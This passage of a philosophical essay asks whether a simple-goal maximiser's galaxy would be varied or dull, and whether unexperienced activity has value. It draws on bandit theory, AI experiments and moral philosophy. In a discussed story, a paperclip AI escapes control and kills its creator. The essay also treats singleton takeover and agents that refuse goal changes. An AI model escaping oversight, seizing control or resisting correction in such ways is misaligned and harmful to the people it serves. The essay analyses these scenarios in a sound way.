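where n is the number of times the player has tried that machine and α is a constant above 2. The player then picks the machine with the highest score. A machine that the player has rarely tried gets a large bonus, so the player checks it occasionally. With α = 3, their theorem guarantees that the player in the example loses at most about 830 successes in a million trials, which means choosing the worse method at most 8,300 times. In 10¹² trials the limit is about 16,600.

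Exploration never stops in this model, because the logarithm keeps growing, but doubling the amount of exploration requires squaring the number of trials. Exploration remains rare even with many options. With a million inferior methods, each as hard to rule out as the one in the example, the agent would explore about 2 billion times in 10²⁰ trials, or about once in every 40 billion trials.

This kind of exploration isn't novel either. All 680 exploratory trials use the same inferior method, so an observer would see the agent occasionally switch between two routines. If the prime-finder's situation were like this, its galaxy would be even duller than Yudkowsky suggested.

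The result assumes that the agent chooses from a finite list of options with fixed payoffs. But real research adds new methods to the list, and the payoffs change when the environment does.

### When there are always new methods to find

A toy model shows how much the first assumption matters. Suppose each discovery doubles what the agent gets from a unit of energy, but takes ten times as much energy as the one before. The agent should then make the next discovery whenever it takes less than half of the remaining energy. For any large starting supply, research takes between about 5% and 53% of the energy, whereas the corresponding share in the bandit problem shrinks toward zero.

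But a lot of research may yield few discoveries. Suppose the agent has 4 × 10⁷⁷ units of energy, the first discovery takes ten units, and each later one takes ten times as much as the one before. The agent will then use 28% of its energy on research and make only 77 discoveries, the last of which takes a quarter of the total. If the first discovery took two units and each later one took only twice as much as the one before, there would be 256. If the energy needed never rose, the agent would use nearly all of its energy on research and have little left for its goal. So the model is consistent with either variety or repetition, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and nobody knows that for number theory over billions of years.

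One theorem seems to imply an endless supply of improvements. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest algorithm. For any computable speed-up, such as cutting 2ⁿ steps to n, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The replacement can be sped up in the same way, without end.

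Blum's speed-up theorem is weaker support for endless variety than it seems. Blum constructed the problems specially for his proof, and there is no general method for turning a program into a faster one. The theorem also allows the speed-up to fail on finitely many inputs. A galaxy can handle only finitely many inputs, so the speed-up might fail on all of them.

Finding primes is also a different sort of problem, because a fast test can check the answers. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method for solving such problems that takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest possible method. It runs every program side by side, gives a program of length L bits about 2⁻ᴸ of the running time, and checks each output. A prime-finder that knew Levin's method could in principle run it forever without doing any more number theory.

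In practice, the constant is too large for Levin's method to be useful. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, the method takes about 10³⁰¹ times as long as running that program directly. With 4 × 10⁷⁷ erasures, the galaxy could search only programs of up to about 257 bits, or roughly 32 characters of text. So the prime-finder would still do better to think than to run this search. Both Blum's theorem and Levin's method are about what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a civilisation with a finite supply of energy can only handle inputs up to a certain size.

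Logan Zoellner, who writes about AI and describes himself as a mathematician, used a related point against Yudkowsky in 2022. Zoellner noted that mathematicians have a long list of undecidable problems, which no single program can solve in every case. The best known is deciding whether a given program will ever stop. If any of these problems matter for filling the universe with paperclips, Zoellner argued, an ideal maximiser has infinitely many interesting maths problems ahead of it. Zoellner also denied that boredom is unique to humans. Fruit flies and the coast guard both search in patterns called Lévy flights, which mix many short moves with a few very long ones, because these patterns suit their kind of search. Zoellner concluded that a superintelligent machine would search even better and so have better boredom.

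A commenter replied that a problem can be undecidable in general without causing trouble in practice, and that engineers usually work around the hard cases. This seems right for primes, since a program can decide whether any given number is prime. The prime-finder would run into undecidability if it tried to determine whether its method was the best possible, because no program can do that for every method. But an agent that can't prove its method is the best has no reason to keep looking unless it also expects further searching to be worthwhile. The Lévy flights have a similar limitation, because a searcher stops using a search pattern once it finds its target, as a coast guard crew does when it finds a missing boat.

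Zoellner's argument works better for other goals. The *busy beaver* number for n is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) can take before it stops, when started on a blank tape. The first five are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. To establish the sixth, an agent has to show that every six-state machine that runs for more than that number of steps never stops. No program can do this for all n, and any consistent set of axioms that a program can list settles only finitely many of the numbers. An agent that wanted as many busy beaver numbers as possible would therefore eventually need new axioms as well as new proofs. Its goal is about as simple as the prime-finder's, but no fixed routine would be enough, so the simplicity of a goal is a poor guide to how repetitive its pursuit will be.

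A changing environment can also keep exploration going. If an agent has to start learning again with a new pair of methods after every million trials, it spends at least about 0.07% of its trials exploring, and that share doesn't fall over time. If the change comes every 10,000 trials, the share is about 4.5%. But a prime-finder's environment changes very little. The primes are the same everywhere and never change, and stars age slowly and predictably, so most surprises would have to come from other agents.

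### *The Last Paperclip*

Zoellner developed the case in a short story, *The Last Paperclip*. In a note at the top, Zoellner describes the story as an attempt to make the best case that a superintelligence is "aligned by definition" for someone who cares only that it is interesting. Zoellner adds that nobody should build a paperclip maximiser.

In the story, a recluse on a distant comet tells an AI called A to make paperclips and forgets the line of code that would give it human values. A escapes from the solar system, which a friendly AI called D governs, and kills the recluse. The two AIs fight for the rest of time. A's probes have to cope alone with unusual stars and unknown aliens, so most are about as intelligent as a human. They explore, fight, and herd clouds of paperclips to stop them from collapsing under their own gravity. They also tell one another stories, because stories pass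 on useful information. No one can settle which probe design is best, so regions disagree about it and sometimes fight something like religious wars.

Zoellner's story vividly depicts varied activity in the service of a simple goal, and one reader said it had convinced them that any AI working on a galactic scale would be well above boring. But most of the probes in the story are makers, which fuse hydrogen into lithium and turn the lithium into paperclips. When the matter runs out, the surviving probes wait around a black hole for almost all of the story's timespan, and one of them makes a single paperclip every few eons.

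Zoellner later conceded that keeping the war endless had required giving D a head start, so that it could always outrun A. The commenter who had replied about undecidable problems thought that in reality the stalemate would break almost at once, followed by trillions of years of plain paperclip-making. The commenter compared this to games. A professional who crushes a weaker player at Go leaves a simple, regular board. Weak players have few coherent strategies and average players have many, but the number shrinks again as players approach perfection. A player who knew the right trick could finish *Elden Ring*, a vast game that takes most people many hours, in under seven minutes, mainly by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot.

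Zoellner said that such speedruns are fun to watch. The commenter answered that working one out can be fascinating, but only once, after which the optimal run is the same every time. Zoellner accepted that a paperclip maximiser would be much less interesting if physics contained a trick of that kind, and suggested sorting games by whether perfect play is interesting. It would be dull in noughts and crosses but interesting in the busy beaver game. Primes are hard to place because perfect play at listing them looks dull, but nobody knows what perfect play at finding enormous ones would look like.

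Another reader expected evolution to restart when the probes began turning one another into paperclips, because probes that cared more about survival would kill the rest. The reply was that evolution requires copies that vary, variations that affect success, and enough generations for this to matter. Settling a galaxy takes very few generations. If the number of occupied stars doubles with each generation, 37 doublings take it from one to more than 10¹¹.

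After that there is plenty of time for copying errors to build up, but the machines can catch them. Suppose the machines at 10¹¹ stars copy their software every thousand years for ten billion years, making 10¹⁸ copies. Suppose also that each copy carries a 256-bit check code, which a damaged copy passes only by luck. Even if every copy were damaged, the chance that any would pass is about 1 in 10⁵⁹. Copying errors alone therefore won't turn the prime-finder's machines into an evolving ecosystem. Their goal could still change if they deliberately rewrote their own software, or if the original design had a flaw that every copy shared.

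Arun suggests that variety could survive without error. The system might deliberately run machines with different software and keep whatever works best. This would make sense as long as the differences kept leading to improvements.

### Rivals and the survival of silly goals

Rivals are the best candidate for something that never stops changing. If another civilisation studies the prime-finder's defences and adapts to them, a fixed routine becomes dangerous. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a bandit problem in which the owner of a rigged casino sets the payouts and may try to hurt the player. The player has to choose partly at random, because the owner can predict any fixed rule. The standard guarantee for K machines over T trials is that regret, the player's shortfall compared with always using the best single machine, is at most √(2TK ln K). For two machines and a million trials, that limit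 is about 1,700 successes, compared with a minimum of about 68 in the earlier example.

But unpredictable behaviour can still be monotonous. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. Two perfect players could do this for a billion years without either having a new idea. Rivalry leads to continuing invention only if new moves keep becoming possible, as they do for a while in real warfare and might do forever.

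Competition could also remove the prime-finder, which is the concern behind Tyler's remark that primes are a silly extra that would put a civilisation at a disadvantage. A 2026 debate about the *orthogonality thesis* took up the same idea. The thesis is Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* also gives a strong form, which holds that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal is no harder than pursuing the goal itself. For example, if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them.

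In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but doubts that it would last. It would have to work out what counts as a paperclip every time its understanding of physics changed fundamentally, keep caring about paperclips after learning that its goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make it more adaptable. Lumpenspace argues that each of these would put it at a disadvantage against agents that simply want more intelligence and power, and expects agents that value intelligence itself to win over time. As weak evidence, lumpenspace points to human history, in which evolved drives for food and status led to category theory and rockets.

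The first of those difficulties hardly applies to primes. A new theory of physics might leave it unclear what counts as a paperclip, but 101 will be prime whatever matter turns out to be made of. The prime-finder is therefore a harder case for lumpenspace than the usual paperclip example.

The size of the disadvantage also matters. Suppose two civilisations start with one star each, and each time the prime-finder doubles its territory, its rival's territory grows by a factor of 2.02. When the prime-finder has 10¹¹ stars, the rival has about 45% more. A civilisation that started just one doubling earlier than the prime-finder would have twice as many stars as it does. During the initial expansion, a small handicap therefore matters less than an early start. It would matter much more in a contest lasting millions of generations.

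The essay discusses this problem as the *singleton* objection. A singleton is a single agent that controls everything in reach. A machine with a silly goal might need to win only once, because it would then have no rivals left to select against it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that staying in control forever is a hard intellectual problem, since the winner has to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it can't fully model. In the comments, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire both dominated their worlds for a time, and neither escaped the pressure to adapt.

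That reply shows that a singleton must stay clever, but not that it would give up its goal. Empires are also a poor comparison for machines that can check their copies to one part in 10⁷⁷. One critic objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build, so evidence about which minds tend to win doesn't count against it. That is a fair defense of the thesis's weak form, but lumpenspace had already granted that form. Which minds tend to win is also more relevant to the future of a galaxy.

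It is also unclear whether selection favours intelligence. A commenter on the essay said that ants do extremely well with little of it, and suggested that swarms of simple agents that copy themselves quickly could beat very clever ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The critic of Zoellner's story had a similar worry about *Core War*, a game in which small programs try to destroy one another in a computer's memory. When resources are tight, the winner is typically a very simple program that copies or attacks quickly.

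Competition doesn't clearly support Tyler's view. It might keep a prime-finder inventive, or it might replace the prime-finder with something that loves intelligence or something that just spreads and consumes resources. In the last two cases, a prime-finder would no longer control the galaxy, so how varied the galaxy was would be little evidence of what simple goals lead to.

### What happens in experiments

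Some experimental evidence bears on how long competition keeps producing new behaviour. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each game began with a period when the hiders could prepare and nobody scored. After that, the hiders got +1 at each moment if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching or using objects.

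Over nearly half a billion games, the agents went through six strategies. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. The hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Much later, the seekers found they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected. Finally, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes and ramps first.

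The sequence ended there. The result supports Tyler on one point, because a one-line reward led to tool use that nobody had asked for. It also supports Yudkowsky, because new strategies became rarer and then stopped once one side had a reply that the other could not beat with the objects available. But the world was small, and a richer one would presumably have kept producing new strategies for longer.

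More recent systems search through computer programs, which have far more room for novelty than boxes and ramps. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps a varied population of the good ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had relied on since 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

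The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Over 80 rounds, its score on a standard set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%. It kept an archive of earlier versions, including weak ones from which some of the best later versions descended. When the researchers removed the archive and let the system build only on its latest version, it made much less progress. This is good evidence for Tyler's claim that variety is useful even to a system judged by a single fixed measure.

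These results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 make an early end to discovery less likely than the hide-and-seek experiment might suggest. But people chose the problems and the scores, and a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine lasted only about two weeks. AlphaEvolve's matrix method is also an example of what Yudkowsky described. It took a long search to find, but a computer can now repeat its 48 multiplications any number of times without searching again.

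## Does the activity have value if no one experiences it?

Suppose Tyler is right on every point so far, and the prime-finder keeps inventing new mathematics and machinery for billions of years. One reply to Tyler's comment accepted the science and still put a low value on the galaxy. The commenter wrote that it would look like an avalanche of expanding machinery from the outside, with "no-one home" inside to marvel at any of it. The commenter came to this view after noticing that they liked science for the experience of finding out the answer.

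That explains why one person likes science, but it doesn't show that science has no other value. Parents may love their children because evolution gave them that feeling, without thinking that their children matter only as a source of it.

Another reader responded to Tyler's remark that paperclips are no more boring than DNA. They imagined an unthinking strain of bacteria that never mutates and turns everything within reach into copies of itself, and rated that future no higher than one in which all life dies out. Most people would probably agree. But the bacteria lack both experience and science, so the example can't show which absence makes the future worthless.

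Yudkowsky's example in *Value is Fragile* isolates experience better. He imagines a mind that doesn't value experience and makes genuine discoveries that nobody enjoys. He admits that he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. If it is possible, he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

Yudkowsky doesn't think experience is enough, though. The civilisation he hopes for has sentient beings who enjoy their lives, don't repeat the same experience forever, and care about something besides their own pleasant feelings.

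In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes how a civilisation might lose conscious experience without anyone choosing that. He imagines people who have copied their minds into computers and compete for work. Because it is cheaper to buy a skill such as arithmetic from a specialised module than to maintain it oneself, they hand over one mental function after another, until little is left but modules trading with one another. The result could be more intricate and more intelligent than anything that exists today, yet contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he compares it to a Disneyland without children.

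The theme park comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show. A theme park is pointless without visitors because people build theme parks for visitors, whereas the prime-finder builds its machinery to find primes. Whether that machinery is still pointless depends on whether all value has to benefit somebody, which is the question at issue.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended a principle of that sort in *The Methods of Ethics*. He found that nothing people commonly judge to be good seemed good apart from some consciousness or feeling. He granted that a person may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who possesses it, which is close to the prime-finder's attitude. But he held that knowledge exists only in minds, so on his view a list of primes that no mind ever grasped would not be knowledge. He also held that, on reflection, it is reasonable to seek knowledge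 only as far as it contributes to the happiness or excellence of human existence.

### Worlds that nobody sees

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked Sidgwick's principle in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore asks the reader to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, a heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived or could ever live in either. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. If he was right, beauty can make a world better even if no one ever experiences it, and this one case is enough to refute Sidgwick's principle.

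Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, explains the method behind the example, a method Moore called isolation. To find out whether a thing has intrinsic value, one imagines that it exists entirely alone and asks whether its existence would be good. The same method can be used to compare an unconscious prime-finder's galaxy with an empty one.

However, Moore's intuition might not favour the prime-finder. The prime-finder's collectors surround every star, so the galaxy would give off little but waste heat instead of starlight. Someone who cares about unseen sunsets could easily prefer the untouched galaxy. Someone who holds Moore's view would reach Tyler's only by finding the proofs and the engineering beautiful, or by thinking, as some philosophers do, that complexity or unity is good in itself.

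Later in the same book, Moore conceded that beauty on its own has little value at most, and may have none, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005). In *Ethics* (1912) he wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942, Lamb reports, he held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience.

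So Moore, the best-known defender of unseen value, ended up close to Sidgwick on this point. His change of mind is weak evidence by itself, because he thought nobody could prove such claims either way. But there is a good explanation for why his two worlds seemed so convincing in 1903. Nobody lives in Moore's beautiful world, but the reader still imagines seeing it. Picturing a sunset means picturing how it looks from somewhere, to an eye that sees colours, and the reader enjoys the picture. The reader is also the one who feels disgust at the heap of filth.

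Moore's own definition of beauty leaves open whether a beautiful world has any value when no one contemplates it, which makes doubts about its value harder to dismiss. He called a thing beautiful if admiring contemplation of it is good in itself, so his definition implies only that it would be good for someone to contemplate such a world.

### The last person

Seventy years after *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher Richard Routley proposed a case that includes a person. The last man, who has survived the collapse of the world, sets out to destroy every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley thought this was plainly wrong. He used the case against a principle he found at the core of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man does neither, at least if "others" means other people, so the principle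 permits what he does and must be false if his actions are wrong.

Lamb points out that this claim establishes little by itself. It is about a wrong action, and Routley never says in his 1973 paper that the plants and animals have intrinsic value. Adding that they do is a natural way to explain the wrongness, since nobody will be around to find the forests useful. But there are other explanations. Perhaps the last man seems wicked because he is destroying things wantonly.

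Routley anticipated this with a second case. A large final generation knows that radiation has made everyone sterile. These people humanely kill the wild animals, farm all the arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They have respectable reasons, such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping everybody employed so that nobody broods on extinction. Routley still thought they behaved badly. If the reader agrees, spite can't be the whole explanation.

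Neither case isolates experience, because many of the victims are animals, which can presumably feel, and even a painless death deprives them of whatever they would have felt later. A 1974 version by the philosopher Stanley Benn avoids this problem by using works of art. Benn supposed that everyone was certain to die next Christmas Day, and suggested that anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same moment. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction.

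The case also adapts to primes. The last conscious being in the galaxy is about to die, beside a switch that would shut down all the unconscious machinery. Many people would be somewhat reluctant to press it. They might think that pressing it would be vandalism, an insult to the builders, or rash in case somebody turned up later. To remove these motives, suppose that nobody will ever turn up, and that after the death a stray rock either hits the switch or narrowly misses it. Anyone who still hopes the rock misses has an intuition that supports Tyler's view and doesn't depend on anybody's character.

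Taking the person away from the switch removes most of the distractions, but it seems to remove most of the feeling too.

Don Mannison, an early critic of Routley, asked what anyone could say to people who don't share the intuition. He thought a survey of people's answers would not help, because the question is which answer is right. His own view was that a world without valuers is a world without values. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, reject attempts to secure such a view by definition. People already understand the word "value", and ordinary usage doesn't restrict it to what concerns humans, so a definition that does is a substantive claim that others may reject. For the same reason, defining value as restricted to conscious beings can't establish that unfelt activity is worthless, though it might be.

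Moore's work also suggests a compromise. His principle of organic unities holds that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts would be worth separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, if the parts have values a and b on their own, the whole has the value

a + b + c

where c comes from their combination. Let a be the value of a pleasant feeling, b the value of a discovery that nobody experiences, and c the value of someone enjoying a discovery they have really made. With a = 2, b = 0 and c = 10, unfelt science is worth nothing and idle pleasure is worth 2, but a mathematician who enjoys a real proof is worth 12. Moore used the principle against Sidgwick, who had argued that because nothing would be good without pleasure, pleasure must be the only good. Even if pleasure is necessary, other things may add a great deal once it is present.

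This gives Tyler a fallback. Rich science could account for most of the value in the prime-finder's galaxy, provided that someone there enjoys it.

### Would anyone be home?

Another commenter thought that someone might experience the activity. They pointed out that if we had never met human beings and were speculating about what evolution might produce, we could easily imagine complex social creatures who solve hard problems without conscious experience, and we would have been wrong. An algorithm that makes scientific discoveries for a paperclip fleet might work better with conscious experience, or might barely work without it.

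The more general case for machine consciousness rests on functionalism, the view that what matters for a mind is what its parts do, not what they are made of. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes the argument that if the brain is a very complex computing system, and engineers reproduce its key functions in a machine, nothing prevents sentience from appearing there too. This supports the claim that machines that work like brains could be conscious, but it gives weaker support for consciousness in a prime-finder, which would copy the brain's functions only where they helped to find primes.

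On the other side, some very capable programs don't seem to feel anything. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a simple program that solves calculus problems, probably better than most humans, though few people would call it conscious. The Lucas–Lehmer test is similar. But both are narrow procedures. People who think experience comes with complex problem-solving mean the planning and theorising that produced these procedures.

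In *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) argue that even general intelligence doesn't require experience. On their account, animals inherited nervous systems full of automatic reactions, and higher reasoning became possible only once the animal had experiential awareness. Engineers who start afresh don't inherit these reactions, so they could design a machine of any level of intelligence with no experience. This would explain why humans are conscious without implying that clever machines must be, which answers the commenter's analogy. But the argument depends on their being right about what awareness does in animals, and even then it shows only that an unconscious prime-finder is possible, not that one is likely.

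*Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) treats intelligence and experience as separate scales. Brain tissue grown in a dish might have some experience and little intelligence, and a superintelligent machine might be the reverse. These examples only illustrate the distinction, since nobody has measured experience in either.

More recent work has not closed the gap. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science can't currently determine whether AI systems have subjective experience, and notes that uncertainty remains even about unborn humans and people with disorders of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets aside the question of why there is any experience at all, which David Chalmers called the hard problem, and focuses on which mechanisms go with which experiences. It counts even one felt distinction between things going well and things going badly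 as rich experience in its sense. A prime-finder must register whether its search is going well, but this doesn't show that it feels anything, since a thermostat registers whether a room is too cold and hardly anyone thinks it has feelings.

Greater ability doesn't settle whether machines have experiences either. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude is strong evidence of what machines can do in number theory, but it is almost no evidence of whether they feel anything while doing it. High confidence either way seems unjustified.

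The prime-finder has billions of years to revise its design, so its incentives also matter. If certain kinds of computing automatically produce experience, experience will exist wherever the prime-finder needs them. If experience is optional and takes energy, the prime-finder will remove it, much as the competitors in Bostrom's scenario do. If only research involves experience, the number of conscious minds depends on how much research there is. A galaxy that has settled into testing one candidate after another might then have almost no conscious minds, even if all its mathematicians had been conscious.

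### Flourishing, suffering or feeling little

Even if the workers are conscious, Tyler's critics saw no reason to expect them to be happy. One pointed out that the machine could enslave its scientists before disposing of them. Commenters on *Paperclips can't fight back* also worried about torment.

The work itself could go either way. Near the current record, only about one candidate in several million gives a Mersenne prime, so a mind that felt each failure as keenly as each success would have a wretched time. But a sensible mind would expect to fail. Suppose that success counts as 1 and failure as 0, that the chance of success is q, and that what the mind feels is the difference between the result and what it expected. A success then feels like 1 − q and a failure like −q, and the average is

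q(1 − q) − (1 − q)q = 0

A mind with accurate expectations would feel nothing on average. If bad surprises hurt twice as much as good ones please, the average falls to −q(1 − q), where q is the chance of success, which is slightly negative. A designer could also add constant contentment or dread if either improved the work. Nobody knows whether machine feelings would follow a rule like this, but if they did, small design details would determine whether the average feeling was good or bad.

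An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the galaxy's value. Suppose the workers have a 40% chance of being conscious. If they are, a year of life is worth +10 for a worker that flourishes, +0.5 for one that feels little, and −10 for one that suffers. Also suppose that activity no one experiences is worth nothing.

| Assumptions | Flourish | Feel little | Suffer | Value per worker-year if conscious | Expected value per worker-year |
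|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 50% | 20% | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| Suffering more likely | 20% | 50% | 30% | −0.75 | −0.3 |
| Suffering counts double (−20) | 30% | 50% | 20% | −0.75 | −0.3 |

With a million workers at each of 10¹¹ stars, the expected total is +5 × 10¹⁶ a year in the starting case and −3 × 10¹⁶ in the others. A small change in the assumptions is enough to make the total negative. If the chance of feeling little stays at 50%, the chance of suffering only has to pass about 26%. The table's doubled weight for suffering is less lopsided than the view of Moore, who thought intense pain a great evil and pleasure by itself a very minor good.

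A higher chance of consciousness would not make the expected value in the last two rows positive. At 80%, it would be −0.6 per worker-year instead of −0.3. If only experience counts, the probability of consciousness affects the size of the expected value but not its sign.

The totals in the last two rows could become positive again if unfelt activity had some value. Suppose that a worker's activity is worth 0.4 a year whether or not anyone feels it, in addition to any welfare. Both rows then come to +0.1. Since 0.4 is only 4% of the value of a flourishing worker's year, a fairly modest version of Tyler's view could decide whether the galaxy is better than an empty one. Moore also gave unseen beauty some value in 1903, but he called it negligible beside the consciousness of beauty, and a value that small would not change the sign.

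The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If the prime-finder copies one design everywhere, its workers will tend to flourish together or suffer together. In the starting case, there is then a 60% chance that the workers experience nothing, a 20% chance that they feel little, a 12% chance that they flourish and an 8% chance that 10¹⁷ minds are in misery. An empty galaxy is worth exactly zero. At these odds, someone who maximises expected value would choose the prime-finder, while someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes could reasonably choose the empty galaxy.

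## Can complexity be good in itself?

If activity that no one experiences has even a little value, the prime-finder's galaxy could be better than an empty one. Anyone who thinks such activity has value needs to say what makes it valuable, and complexity is an obvious candidate. The prime-finder's galaxy contains machines and proofs that took a great deal of work to develop, and an empty galaxy contains nothing like them.

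People who call complexity valuable may mean different things. Some hold that complexity is sufficient for value, so that a complex thing is good whatever else is true of it. Others count complexity as one good among several, which pain or injustice can outweigh. A more cautious view is that complexity matters only as a sign of other goods, such as the knowledge, friendship and art that complex societies tend to contain. This view doesn't help Tyler, because the prime-finder's galaxy may lack those goods.

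### Organised complexity

In *Universal Ethics*, a chapter from 2019, Vidal and Delahaye treat complexity as sufficient for value. They want an ethics that any intelligent being, including a machine or an extraterrestrial, could use to assign a value to any physical object. They complain that an ethics centred on humans gives no way to judge whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly discovered planet full of life.

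Vidal and Delahaye start from the fact that people already try to keep, copy and share living things, books, works of art and scientific theories. They argue that all of these have a rich structure that took a long time to produce. To measure this, they settle on logical depth, which is roughly the computing time needed to produce a thing from its shortest description. On their view, a thing has more value the harder it would be to rebuild. They reject energy as a measure because an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to make but isn't complex, and because a measure based on the energy flowing through a system would give a painting a score of zero. They also reject the amount of information, because random strings contain the most.

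They derive three duties: to preserve organised complexity, to increase it, and to promote whatever preserves or increases it. The duty to promote is recursive. A mathematician who proves a theorem adds complexity directly. Publishing the theorem in a book makes it less likely to disappear, founding a library protects the book, and supporting a government that pays for libraries protects the library. Even a fairly simple thing, such as a library's alarm, can matter because it protects complex things.

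Vidal and Delahaye name the sequence of primes as an example of something deep, along with the first million digits of π. They also say that compiling tables of primes was important work in the nineteenth century, but that computers can now regenerate the tables so easily that it makes more sense to delete them. They would presumably see some value in the prime-finder's list, but they might not think the small primes are worth storing.

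Vidal and Delahaye argue from what people already value, but their evidence has another explanation. People work hardest on things they expect to be good. A composer may spend years on a symphony because it is promising, so good symphonies will have long histories even if the history adds nothing to their value. Vidal and Delahaye also give Bitcoin as a practical example of the link between depth and intrinsic value, because its record of transactions took so much computing to produce that it is almost impossible to forge. But this is a reason to value the computing as a means, since few people would still want the old record if someone invented an equally secure one that took a second to compute.

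Some of the objections they answer are practical. No program can calculate the logical depth of every object, but they hope approximations will be good enough. It is also unclear where an object's history begins. A person's might start at birth, at the origin of life or with the universe. They reply that measures based on energy have the same problem, which is true but doesn't solve it.

Strictly applied, Vidal and Delahaye's theory seems to make a genius worth more than an average person. They reply that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and so with social efficiency. That is a sensible policy, but it means equality could be abandoned if it stopped being useful. They think democracies are better than dictatorships at producing diversity, art and science, but accept that people should prefer totalitarian societies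 if those proved better at preserving and creating complexity. They also derive the value of happiness from its effects, such as helping people build skills and relationships, rather than treating it as fundamental.

Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, defends a similar view but thinks logical depth picks out the wrong things. A microprocessor counts as deep only if one includes the history of the people who designed it. The chip then counts as more complex than its designers, because it has their history plus its own.

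Solis prefers a list of features that most complexity scientists accept, including many interacting parts without central control, a flow of energy, and self-organisation. Rainforests, brains and economies have these features. Symphonies and microprocessors don't, so on this view they are valuable only for what they mean to somebody or how they affect somebody. As a test, Solis imagines showing a great painting to an alien, who would see pigment on a canvas.

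The prime-finder's list would have no intrinsic value by this standard. The civilisation that compiled it might have some if it consisted of many local intelligences, but probably less if one authority planned everything. This is odd, since both civilisations could do the same science.

Solis's main argument is that without complex systems there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. This seems to show only that complex systems are extremely useful, because other good things depend on them. Those things depend on the Sun too, yet Solis doesn't think anyone has duties towards it. Solis's reason is that nobody can affect the Sun, rather than that the Sun is simple.

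### Unity across diverse material

The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick gave a more general theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that a thing's value depends mostly on its degree of *organic unity*, which is high when very diverse material is tightly unified. Moore's principle of organic unities has a similar name but isn't a theory of which wholes are valuable.

*The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs Nozick's argument. People rank things within many fields. They prefer paintings that unify varied colours, forms and themes to monotonous ones. They think more highly of Newton's theory than of Kepler's, because it explains more kinds of data with one set of laws. They value humans above worms, and a human body coordinates a much greater variety of parts. Nozick explains all these rankings as responses to organic unity.

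Nozick also thought his theory explained why there seem to be so many different values. Unity takes one form in a painting and another in a life, where it might consist of beliefs and desires that fit into a coherent plan. And he used the theory to explain why it is good to care about valuable things. When we celebrate or cherish something, we join ourselves to it, which creates a further unity.

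*The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* calls the evidence for the theory underwhelming, because Nozick cites writers who agree with him about art and biology but doesn't survey those fields or engage with contrary views. It also points out that the theory is hard to reconcile with human equality, since people surely differ in how much diverse material they unify. Nozick thought organic unity was the most important good, but he left room for others such as pleasure, so his theory fits the view that complexity is one good among several.

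The prime-finder does well on unity, since everything in its galaxy serves one purpose, but its diversity is in doubt. Nozick gave no formula, but scoring unity and diversity from 0 to 1 and multiplying them illustrates the trade-off. Using invented numbers, a prime-finder with a unity of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1 gets 0.09, while a quarrelsome human world with a unity of 0.4 and a diversity of 0.8 gets 0.32. A cloud of dust gets close to zero because its grains, though all different, have almost nothing to do with one another.

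Nozick might not give the prime-finder even this much if nobody were conscious. He thought a person could lose value without feeling the loss, as when an immoral man's life is less valuable but he doesn't notice or care. But he also thought the existence of values, though not their character, depends partly on minds, so a galaxy without minds would be a difficult case for him.

### Informational objects and cosmic evolution

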